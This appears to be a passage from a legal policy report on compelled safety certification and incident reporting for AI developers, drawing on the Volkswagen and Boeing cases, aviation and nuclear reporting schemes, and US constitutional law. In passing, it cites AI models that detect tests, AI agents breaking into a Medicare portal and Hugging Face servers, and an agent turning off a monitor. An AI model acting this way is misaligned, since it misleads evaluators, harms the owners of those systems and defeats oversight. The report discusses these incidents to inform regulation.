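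The cars really did pass the laboratory test, so an officer could have sworn truthfully to every measurement in the application and the EPA would have been just as badly misled. Repeating the test would not have helped officials, because the software would have detected that test too. AI models that detect tests pose a similar problem, though they may do so without anyone having programmed them to.

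The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European regulators that diesels sold under stricter American rules were cleaner, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure some. In 2013 they loaded portable equipment into a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads, taking the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Both Volkswagens had passed emissions tests in a California state laboratory, but the engineers reported in May 2014 that on the road the Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW had mostly stayed within it.

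The engineers had no access to Volkswagen's software, so they could show that something was wrong but not what it was. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. In December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update meant to fix the problem, but California's tests showed that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen later admitted in its plea agreement that it had used software updates to make cars better at recognising the test. In August 2015 an employee told California officials about the cheating, against his supervisors' instructions. The company formally confessed on 3 September, while the EPA and California were refusing to approve its 2016 diesels. The outside measurements gave regulators a reason to keep asking, but they got the full answer only with an insider's help and the power to block sales.

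Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones. It had already agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back or repair most of the American cars and fund related environmental programmes. An American court sentenced James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt, who managed the company's dealings with American emissions regulators, got seven years.

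Within a week of publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it would also test cars under conditions they might meet in normal driving. The European Union added road tests to its approval process from 2017. Both changes make it harder to design a car just to pass the test, but a carmaker that knows the rules of a road test can still try to exploit them.

### What Boeing's training regulator didn't know

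The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. The Aircraft Evaluation Group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much training pilots of older 737s would need to fly the MAX. Boeing wanted the group to accept a short computer course. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

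Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, would operate only in rare, high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 its engineers extended the software to low speeds, including just after take-off. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, saw MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator that November. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its draft training report, saying the software worked "way outside the normal operating envelope". The FAA published the report in July 2017 without mentioning MCAS, and the airlines' manuals and training also largely left it out.

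On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered MCAS repeatedly soon after take-off from Jakarta. The crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The Aircraft Evaluation Group learned only after the crash that MCAS could operate at low speed. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which also crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

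Other Boeing employees had disclosed the extended software to a different part of the FAA, which judged whether the aircraft was fit to fly, so the agency had the information that its training group lacked. A law that requires AI developers to certify facts to one office should ensure that those facts reach every office that relies on them, especially if one office handles models and another handles incidents.

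According to Forkner, his first statements were honest but became false when the engineers changed the software. A certificate signed once, before release, would not cover such a change. The NRC's section 50.9 addresses this situation by requiring a licensee to report information with significant implications for public safety within two working days of identifying it, even if nobody has asked. AI certification would need a similar duty, so that a developer that certified a model's safeguards in March and weakened them in May would have to correct the certificate.

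An independent check might also have caught the omission. Forkner had noticed the software's behaviour while flying a simulator, and an FAA pilot flying the same simulator at low speed could have noticed it too. But an inspector has to know what to look for or have enough time to look widely, and the group believed that MCAS was irrelevant to ordinary flying.

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. In January 2021 the department agreed to defer the prosecution in exchange for just over $2.5 billion. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went to the relatives of people who died.

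Two days before the agreement was due to expire in January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. The department concluded that Boeing had broken its promise to set up an effective fraud-prevention programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because it gave the court too little say over the company's monitor. In May 2025 the department stopped seeking a conviction. Boeing committed about $1.1 billion, including a second penalty of $243.6 million, more money for the families, and spending on compliance and safety. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025 at the government's request. He doubted that the dismissal served the public interest but thought he had no power to refuse. Some of the families asked an appeals court to overturn it.

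Prosecutors charged only Forkner over the statements about MCAS. A jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of fraud in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. His lawyers had said that the chat message was about a malfunctioning simulator, and argued at trial that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him.

### Firms paid, and some employees went to prison

The companies paid in all three cases, but outcomes for individuals varied widely and had little to do with how much harm resulted. Two men were convicted over Davis-Besse, where nobody was hurt, while nobody has been convicted over the two crashes that killed 346 people. Convictions depended more on whether prosecutors could prove what a particular person knew. Liang and Schmidt pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide that question. Forkner's message looked like a confession, but a jury acquitted him.

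American courts convicted no senior executive over any of these statements. American prosecutors charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. He denies wrongdoing, and his trial in Germany stopped in 2024 because of his health. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million in 2022 to settle the SEC's claims that after the crashes he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. He did not admit or deny the claims, which did not concern what Boeing had told the FAA's training group.

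German courts have convicted somewhat more senior people. In 2023 Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, confessed to fraud by omission for letting the company keep selling diesels after he had reason to suspect them. He received a suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million. Two years later, another court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison.

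These outcomes suggest that an executive's signature will not by itself put responsibility at the top. At Davis-Besse an executive signed under oath, but prosecutors charged the lower-ranking people who had looked at the tapes or written the captions. A vice president who certifies something "to the best of my knowledge" risks liability only for what he knew, unless he must also declare that he asked the people who would know.

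Even so, someone has to discover that the certificate is false. Goyal's objections stayed inside the company, and the hole in the reactor was found by luck. Volkswagen's cars had been on American roads for about five years before anyone outside the company published measurements that contradicted the certificates. The comparable safeguard for AI would let outsiders choose which logs to read and let them test a model under conditions that the developer had not chosen.

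## Information-sharing laws that protect those who report

Employees at Davis-Besse and Volkswagen who knew the truth risked their jobs if they told it. Some American reporting schemes are meant to remove the fear of reporting. They collect facts without requiring an oath of compliance, and they limit what officials can do to the person or company that supplies the facts.

### Why pilots report to NASA

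On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

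The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, and it recognised that this role would "discourage the aviation community from trusting" the programme, as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

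Anyone can file a report, including air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which a NASA analyst may use to phone with questions. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. It removes anything that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report, so the returned strip is the only proof that the reporter filed it.

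The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from one, to punish anybody. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
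- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it

NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA receives both, with the names still attached. When the FAA moved to cut back even this limited protection in 1979, critics told Congress that removing immunity would be "a return to ignorance".

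The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a monthly average of 8,841 for 2023, and NASA now puts the usual figure above 10,000, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. More than half of those came from airline and air taxi pilots. The total since 1976 exceeds 2.3 million. This volume is good evidence that people in aviation trust the system, but some probably file mainly to protect their licences. The counts also don't measure how often a mistake happens, because a rise might only mean that people have become more willing to file.

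NASA has issued about 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. After one of them, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather. But NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, an American pilot complained in an ASRS report that the 737 MAX flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient". The aircraft kept flying until the second crash four months later.

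### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The American nuclear industry had an accident similar to the TWA one. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Nobody had clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania about this event when they faced the same kind of fault on 28 March 1979. They made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor's core melted.

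That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body whose members include every American operator of a commercial reactor. Members tell INPO about equipment failures and operating errors, and it circulates the lessons. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities inspects each plant, and INPO rates it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare with others.

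Members cooperate partly to avoid embarrassment in front of other chief executives. They also have a financial reason, because the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called nuclear operators "hostages of each other", since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

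These pressures were not enough at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised its management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had closed the plant.

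INPO gives the NRC its reports on significant events on condition that the agency does not publish them without permission. A campaign group sued for access. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the agency withhold the reports because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them to the public. The NRC could have ordered operators to produce similar reports, but it feared that compulsory ones would be less candid. The drawback is that people who live near a reactor can't find out how other operators assess it.

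AI developers would find it harder than nuclear utilities did to run a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1979 most utilities had a monopoly in their own area and lost nothing by telling another utility about a faulty valve, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. They also have no shared insurer, and no American regulator can yet shut down a model as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant.

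### The duty to report atomic inventions

Section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires anyone who makes an invention or discovery "useful in the production or utilization of special nuclear material or atomic energy" to send the government a complete description of it. Special nuclear material means plutonium and enriched uranium. The inventor now has 180 days to report, starting when he first has reason to believe the invention has such a use. The duty applies to private inventors as well as government contractors. It requires no oath, but a willful violation can be a crime.

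An inventor who applies for a patent within the deadline doesn't have to file a separate report, because the Patent Office must show the government any application that discloses such an invention. The government must generally keep both reports and applications confidential.

In return, the act offers inventors a chance of payment. It bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons and promises just compensation to anyone whose existing patent it revoked. An inventor with no right to compensation or royalties can still apply for an award, but only if he has complied with the reporting duty. In 1953, under an earlier version of the act, the government paid $300,000 to use Enrico Fermi and his colleagues' patent on slowing neutrons, a process essential to making plutonium.

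The duty seems to have worked mainly through the Patent Office, which still refers applications about atomic energy to the Department of Energy. The government learned about inventors' work from applications they were already filing to get patents. People who preferred to keep an invention secret had to send the separate report, and there is little public evidence of how many did.

A similar duty for AI would have no equivalent of the Patent Office, since a developer that discovers its model can break into servers has no reason to patent the fact. The trigger would also be harder to apply because a developer, unlike most inventors, may not know what its model can do until somebody tests it. A duty that began when the developer had "reason to believe" something would therefore give developers an incentive not to test.

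### Reporting cyberattacks under CIRCIA

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, ten months after a ransomware attack closed a major fuel pipeline. Covered organisations must report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. They must correct and add to their reports as they learn more. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which warns other likely targets.

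The act also protects organisations that report. Federal, state and local governments may not use information they obtained solely from a CIRCIA report to regulate or punish the organisation that filed it, except where a regulator lets organisations satisfy its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. Opponents in a lawsuit can't use the report, or any draft written only to prepare it, as evidence. The underlying logs and emails stay available to them, so an organisation can't hide evidence of its carelessness by attaching it to a report.

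An organisation that does not report loses much of this protection. CISA can ask it for information and, if it does not answer adequately within 72 hours, issue a subpoena that the Justice Department can enforce in court. CISA may pass what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors and regulators, who may use it against the organisation. The act thus gives a company that has made a mistake a reason to report before anyone asks. No officer has to swear to the report, but knowingly making a materially false statement in it would violate section 1001.

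None of this has yet been tested on private companies, because their duty to report begins only with a final rule. CISA estimated in its 2024 proposal that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that many commenters wanted a narrower rule. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still pending on 11 November, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

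CIRCIA would also miss incidents like the Medicare breach, because it requires the attacked organisation to report. That would have been Services Australia, which had not noticed the breach. A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's server would have no duty to report under CIRCIA unless its own systems were also compromised.

### Reporting what a model can do

Two proposals from 2024 apply these ideas to AI. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, is about capabilities that could cause serious harm but might also help with defence, such as finding security flaws. It borrows from a cybersecurity practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw privately tells people who can fix it before making it public.

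Under the proposal, a "finder", such as the developer, an outside tester or a government evaluator, would report the capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator would check how serious the report was and send it to "defenders", mainly agencies responsible for the relevant danger. In the paper's example, a developer discovers halfway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, and federal agencies use the model to find and repair those flaws. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

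The paper estimates that a coordinator with 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. It lists the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as one candidate for the role, partly because companies might fear it less than a regulator. The FAA chose NASA to collect aviation safety reports for the same reason.

Companies now have reasons not to report dangers. They worry that officials will leak trade secrets, and a tester could break the law by confirming a danger. For example, if a model works out classified facts about nuclear weapons, the person who prompted it might face criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act. The paper recommends legal protection for companies and whistleblowers who report. It also calls for Congress to set up a compulsory system with deadlines, on the grounds that the Defense Production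 Act probably could not support a permanent one.

The paper's experts widely agreed that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A company that feared being punished for not reporting might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while a company unsure whether the legal protection applied might not report at all.

The second proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), covers more kinds of information, including safeguards, incidents and near misses. Developers would tell only the government how they build their models, but they would share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts and other participating developers. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any, which gives companies a reason to join, though a leading developer may think its competitors would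 learn more from it than it would from them.

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, also warn that a duty to disclose test results could discourage developers from testing rigorously. If the government makes reporting compulsory, they suggest protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part, and punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting.

### Can one report serve both learning and enforcement?

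The strongest argument for separating incident reporting from enforcement is that people who expect punishment will say less. For this reason, the designers of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had reports go to an agency that could not punish anyone. In New York, by contrast, the office that receives AI developers' incident reports must consider passing them to the Attorney General, so a developer that describes its mistakes in detail may be giving the state evidence against itself.

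However, the aviation model would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are thousands of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may guess who wrote an anonymous report. A report that an agent broke into a health insurance portal while researching skin medicines would identify OpenAI to anyone who had read the news. Individual engineers might be easier to protect, since hundreds of people at a large developer could have seen the same log.

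The FAA's conditions would also exclude many of the cases that matter most. If Australia had applied them to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 22 August, ten days after its security team wrote up the incident, so its email of 10 September would have been too late. OpenAI had not told the agent to break in, but it had chosen to run the agent without its full safeguards, so it is unclear whether the breach would have counted as inadvertent. A finding of violation would then have disqualified the company from protection for five years. A five-year disqualification is reasonable for a pilot who makes one mistake in a career, but a company that runs millions of agents could lose its protection within a week.

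If the law protects reports too strongly, a company could report the same weakness every month without fixing it. Peach Bottom's managers had heard INPO's criticism for years before the NRC forced them to act on it. People harmed by a company's AI agents would also have a harder time in court if they could not use what the company had told the government.

CIRCIA is a better model for companies because it protects the report but still allows penalties for the conduct it describes. A regulator can penalise a developer for weak safeguards if it proves the case from other evidence, such as logs, witnesses or an inspection. This will lead to disputes over whether investigators would have found that evidence without the report, and a small agency might rarely find it on its own. But it is probably worth giving up some penalties to learn of a dangerous flaw within three days, particularly if other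 developers' models have the same flaw.

A law could give incident reports CIRCIA's protection and also require the company to certify that it has searched its logs and reported every incident it found. A false certificate would carry a penalty. The protection would not stop a prosecutor from proving that the company had hidden an incident, since the evidence would be in its logs and emails.

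## Constitutional limits on compelled statements in the United States

An American developer could challenge a certification law in court by arguing that the First Amendment protects it from being forced to speak, that the Fifth Amendment protects its officers from being forced to incriminate themselves, or that the state has taken its trade secrets without paying for them. No court appears to have ruled on a duty to certify AI safety facts, so the best guidance comes from cases about lawyers' advertisements, share portfolios, drug prices and greenhouse gases.

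### Plain facts about a business

The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that suppress it. Judges normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates the content of someone's speech. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work, which it can seldom do. Laws regulating commercial speech, defined most narrowly as speech that only proposes a sale, get intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial government interest without going much further than necessary.

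The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs.

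In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this test to a notice that California required licensed pregnancy clinics to post. The notice told patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, which many of the clinics opposed. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and that abortion was a controversial topic. It also rejected a second notice, which required unlicensed centres to state that they had no medical licence. This notice stated a plain fact about the centres themselves, but California had shown only a hypothetical harm, and some centres would have had to print the notice in 13 languages in every advertisement.

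The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, gives governments somewhat more freedom to require disclosures. In a 2019 case about health warnings on soft drink advertisements in San Francisco, it found the warning too burdensome but interpreted the general power to require disclosures broadly, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2019), which disapproved of that interpretation.

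A certificate that a company ran a biology test is a much lighter burden than either notice in *NIFLA*, because nobody has to display it to customers. A state could also cite the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins to show that the risk of AI agents getting out of control is more than hypothetical. That would be harder to show for a catastrophe with 50 deaths, the main concern of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

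### Opinions on children and hate speech

California lost two cases in 2024 over laws that required companies to report their judgements. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law for online businesses whose services children were likely to use. Before offering a new feature, a business had to write a report on the risks to children, including the risk that the design would expose them to harmful content, and make a plan to reduce those risks. If the Attorney General requested the report, the business had five business days to provide it, and the Attorney General had to keep it confidential.

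NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued. The Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement because it made businesses give opinions about what might harm children and then act as censors for the state. The court applied strict scrutiny and noted that California could instead have educated parents or encouraged companies to offer content filters.

A report like this closely resembles an AI developer's risk assessment, which also identifies dangers and describes how the company will reduce them. The First Amendment protects most of the content that California worried about children seeing, but it gives no comparable protection to an AI agent that breaks into a server. A safety report on such agents therefore puts less pressure on anyone to suppress lawful speech.

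Less than three weeks later, the same court decided *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how much content they had flagged in each category. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024) quotes the court's view that the reports made a company opine on "whether and how certain controversial categories of content should be moderated". The court reasoned that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but its reasons for them were not. A separate duty to post terms of service, which X had not challenged on appeal, stayed in force, as Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's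 Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) explains.

Even the statistics in the blocked reports would have required X to decide what counts as hate speech. An AI developer required to report how often its agents were "misaligned" could make a similar but weaker objection, but it could hardly object to reporting how often an agent turned off a monitoring program.

### Reports that only an agency reads

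Investment managers who control at least $100 million in certain shares must tell the SEC every quarter what they hold. Full Value Advisors argued that this would give away its investment strategy. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the company. The court considered only the duty to tell the agency, because the SEC had not yet decided whether to publish the information. The judges noted that the SEC was the company's only audience and compared the duty to a witness's duty to give evidence in court, which government needs to function.

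This is the most helpful precedent for the confidential summaries that developers send to California, but it doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit, and it concerned a list of shares, which contains no opinion. In *NetChoice*, California also argued that the reports it required were confidential. The Ninth Circuit replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government will read a statement.

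In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting the names of every charity's largest donors. The state had promised to keep the names secret, then accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential filings on its website. The case concerned donors' freedom of association, which a biology test of an AI model does not threaten. But the leak gives developers a good reason to ask how securely a state will store reports on their models' weaknesses.

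### Drug prices, emissions and training data

More recent rulings have helped the states. An Oregon law requires drug makers to report to a state agency when a drug costs at least $100 a month and they raise its price by 10 percent or more in a year. They must give their costs, revenue and profit, and explain which factors led to the increase. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports are commercial speech because they give economic information about products on the market, and that the law survives intermediate scrutiny.

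Judge Carlos Bea dissented over the explanation of pricing strategy, which he thought should face strict scrutiny, but he agreed that the state could ask for plain facts such as the price, total sales and how long the drug had been on sale. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* interprets the decision as keeping strict scrutiny for reports that require a political or ideological statement. In February 2026, PhRMA, the trade group that lost, asked the Supreme Court to review the case (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

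California passed two climate disclosure laws. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It blocked a requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, because companies would have had to rely on other people's data or on estimates.

The court also blocked the second law, which required companies to report how climate change threatened their finances. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that such reports require companies to predict things such as future legislation and lawsuits, and to make value judgements about how climate change should affect their strategy. The judges treated the reports as noncommercial speech on a politically contested subject and applied strict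 scrutiny. According to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Narrows California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2026), the judges suggested that California could publicise what companies already disclose or give them incentives to report voluntarily.

The two-to-one ruling is preliminary. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked even the reports on a company's own emissions. He did not think facts about a company become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*.

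Only one of these disputes concerns AI, and it is about training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used, including who owned it, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court in Los Angeles in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it compels speech, amounts to a taking of trade secrets, and is too vague to satisfy due process.

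Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request in March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. xAI also claimed that California wanted to influence the views its models express, but the judge found nothing in the statute's language to suggest that (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win (MLex, 2026). xAI appealed, and at the Ninth Circuit on 18 November the judges reportedly seemed sceptical of its case and cited the drug and climate rulings (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

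The Knight First Amendment Institute supports California in that appeal. It argues that courts should apply a relaxed test whenever a law helps a product's users get accurate information about it. This reasoning suits public documents, such as the transparency reports that developers publish with a new model, but applies poorly to confidential certificates, which customers and investors never see. If a company uses a model only internally, like the one behind the Medicare breach, there may be no customers to inform. A state would have to rely on *Full Value* instead, and no court seems to have decided whether that case covers safety reports about an unreleased product.

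### "We ran test X", "we followed our framework", "the risk is acceptable"

A law could ask an officer to certify any of these three statements, and a court would probably treat each one differently.

The statement "We ran test X" is close to a company's report of its own emissions, because it describes something the company did and the officer can check it without taking a position on AI policy. Under the Ninth Circuit's recent decisions, a requirement to certify it would probably survive. A challenge under California's own constitution would be even less likely to succeed, because in *Beeman v. Anthem Prescription Management* the California Supreme Court applied rational basis review, the easiest test for a law to pass, to a law that required factual disclosures in a commercial setting.

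The main legal risk to requiring this statement is that the Supreme Court will agree with Judge Bennett. Even then, California would have a fair argument under strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, and the state has few other ways to learn whether a private company ran a test. The state could run the test itself, but it would not learn what the company knew when it released the model.

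The statement "We followed our framework" can be a fact or an opinion, depending on how precise the framework is. In the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI, an officer who certified compliance would have endorsed the company's reading of an ambiguous phrase. Requiring an officer to endorse such a reading is unlikely, by itself, to make the requirement unconstitutional. American taxpayers sign their returns under penalty of perjury, and many returns depend on debatable legal conclusions, such as whether a trip was for business.

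The state's case is also stronger because the developer writes its own framework, whereas X had to describe its policies in California's categories. But SB 53 specifies which subjects the framework must cover. A developer could argue that the state first made it take positions on catastrophic risk and then made it swear that it had followed them.

The statement "the risk is acceptable" is the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. It combines a prediction about what a model might do and how strangers might misuse it with a value judgement about how much danger the benefits justify. The Ninth Circuit objected to both elements in the climate-risk reports. Whether companies should accept the risks of advanced AI is also a matter of political debate. A chief executive might think the risk is too high for anyone to take, but release a model because he expects a competitor to release a worse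 one. A law requiring this certificate would force him to either endorse a view he rejects or keep the model off the market.

His objection is still weaker than the unions' in *Douds*, and regulators have demanded safety judgements for decades. The NRC made the operator of Davis-Besse justify running the reactor past December, and nobody thought the First Amendment excused it from answering. If a state required developers to get its approval before releasing a model, it could argue that it was regulating the release and that the company's opinion was just part of the application. California, New York and Illinois have no such approval process for AI models.

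A legislature can reduce this risk by asking an officer to certify that the company reached an opinion, rather than to certify the opinion itself. For example, the officer could certify that "on 3 March our safety committee concluded that the risk was acceptable, and its report is attached". The officer would then only be reporting what the committee did. SB 53 already comes close to this by requesting a summary of "any assessment". The FRONTIER Act's stricter wording is easier to challenge, because it may force a company to form an opinion.

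The state could also set the limit itself, for instance by banning the release of any model that scores above a certain level on a biology test. The officer would then certify the score. In *Sanchez*, the court suggested direct limits on emissions as an alternative to compelled reports, so judges would have little reason to object if a state took a similar approach to AI.

### What an officer may refuse to sign

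A company cannot refuse to certify a fact on the ground that the truth would incriminate it. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), which arose from an antitrust investigation of tobacco companies, the Supreme Court held that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury subpoenaed the records of two companies from Randy Braswell, their president and sole shareholder. The Court held that he had to hand them over even if they helped to convict him, because he held them on the companies' behalf. Prosecutors could show the jury the records but could not use his act of handing them over as evidence against him.

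Unlike producing existing records, certifying a fact requires someone to write a new statement. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), the Court held that the government could not make a union officer testify about where missing union records were, although he would have had to produce them if he had them. The same reasoning probably lets an individual refuse to sign a certificate that would help convict him.

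Suppose a chief technology officer certified in March that the company had run every biology test, knowing that it had skipped one. If the June form asks whether all earlier certificates were true, he cannot answer honestly without confessing to a crime. He could decline to sign, but he would have no right to lie. The Supreme Court applied that rule when it upheld Hugh Bryson's conviction for a false union affidavit.

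If a chief executive refused to certify safety facts because they could incriminate him, his company would still have to provide them. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court wrote that a corporation must appoint someone who can supply its information without fear of self-incrimination. A certification law should therefore let a company name a substitute. A law that accepted only the chief executive's signature would give him a real constitutional argument in the few cases where certifying could incriminate him.

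Most certificates would not raise a self-incrimination problem, because the Fifth Amendment privilege protects only against criminal punishment. An officer who admits that the company skipped a test exposes it to a civil fine under SB 53, and he can't avoid that fine by invoking the privilege. Reporting that an AI agent broke into someone else's server is riskier for him, because intentional unauthorised access to a computer can be a federal crime.

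The Supreme Court has struck down reporting duties aimed at people likely to be criminals. In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), members of the Communist Party refused to register with the government. Registering would have meant admitting membership, which prosecutors could use against them under other laws. The Court sided with the members because the duty applied to a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities". In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), it overturned the conviction of a gambler who had not registered for a federal gambling tax. Gambling was illegal in nearly every state, and tax officials passed the registrations on to prosecutors.

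The Supreme Court has given ordinary businesses less protection against self-incrimination. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), wartime price controls required a fruit wholesaler to keep sales records. The Court let the government use those records to convict him of violating the controls. It later explained that this "required records" rule applies when a law's purpose is essentially regulatory, the records are of a kind the business usually keeps, and they have taken on a public aspect.

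An AI developer is much more like the wholesaler than the gambler. Training a model is legal, and developers already keep logs and test results, so a law requiring them to keep these records would probably fit the rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers an account written later, such as an engineer's sworn description of a break-in. *California v. Byers* (1971) offers some support for requiring such an account, because the Court upheld a law that made drivers stop and give their names after an accident, even though this could help the police charge them.

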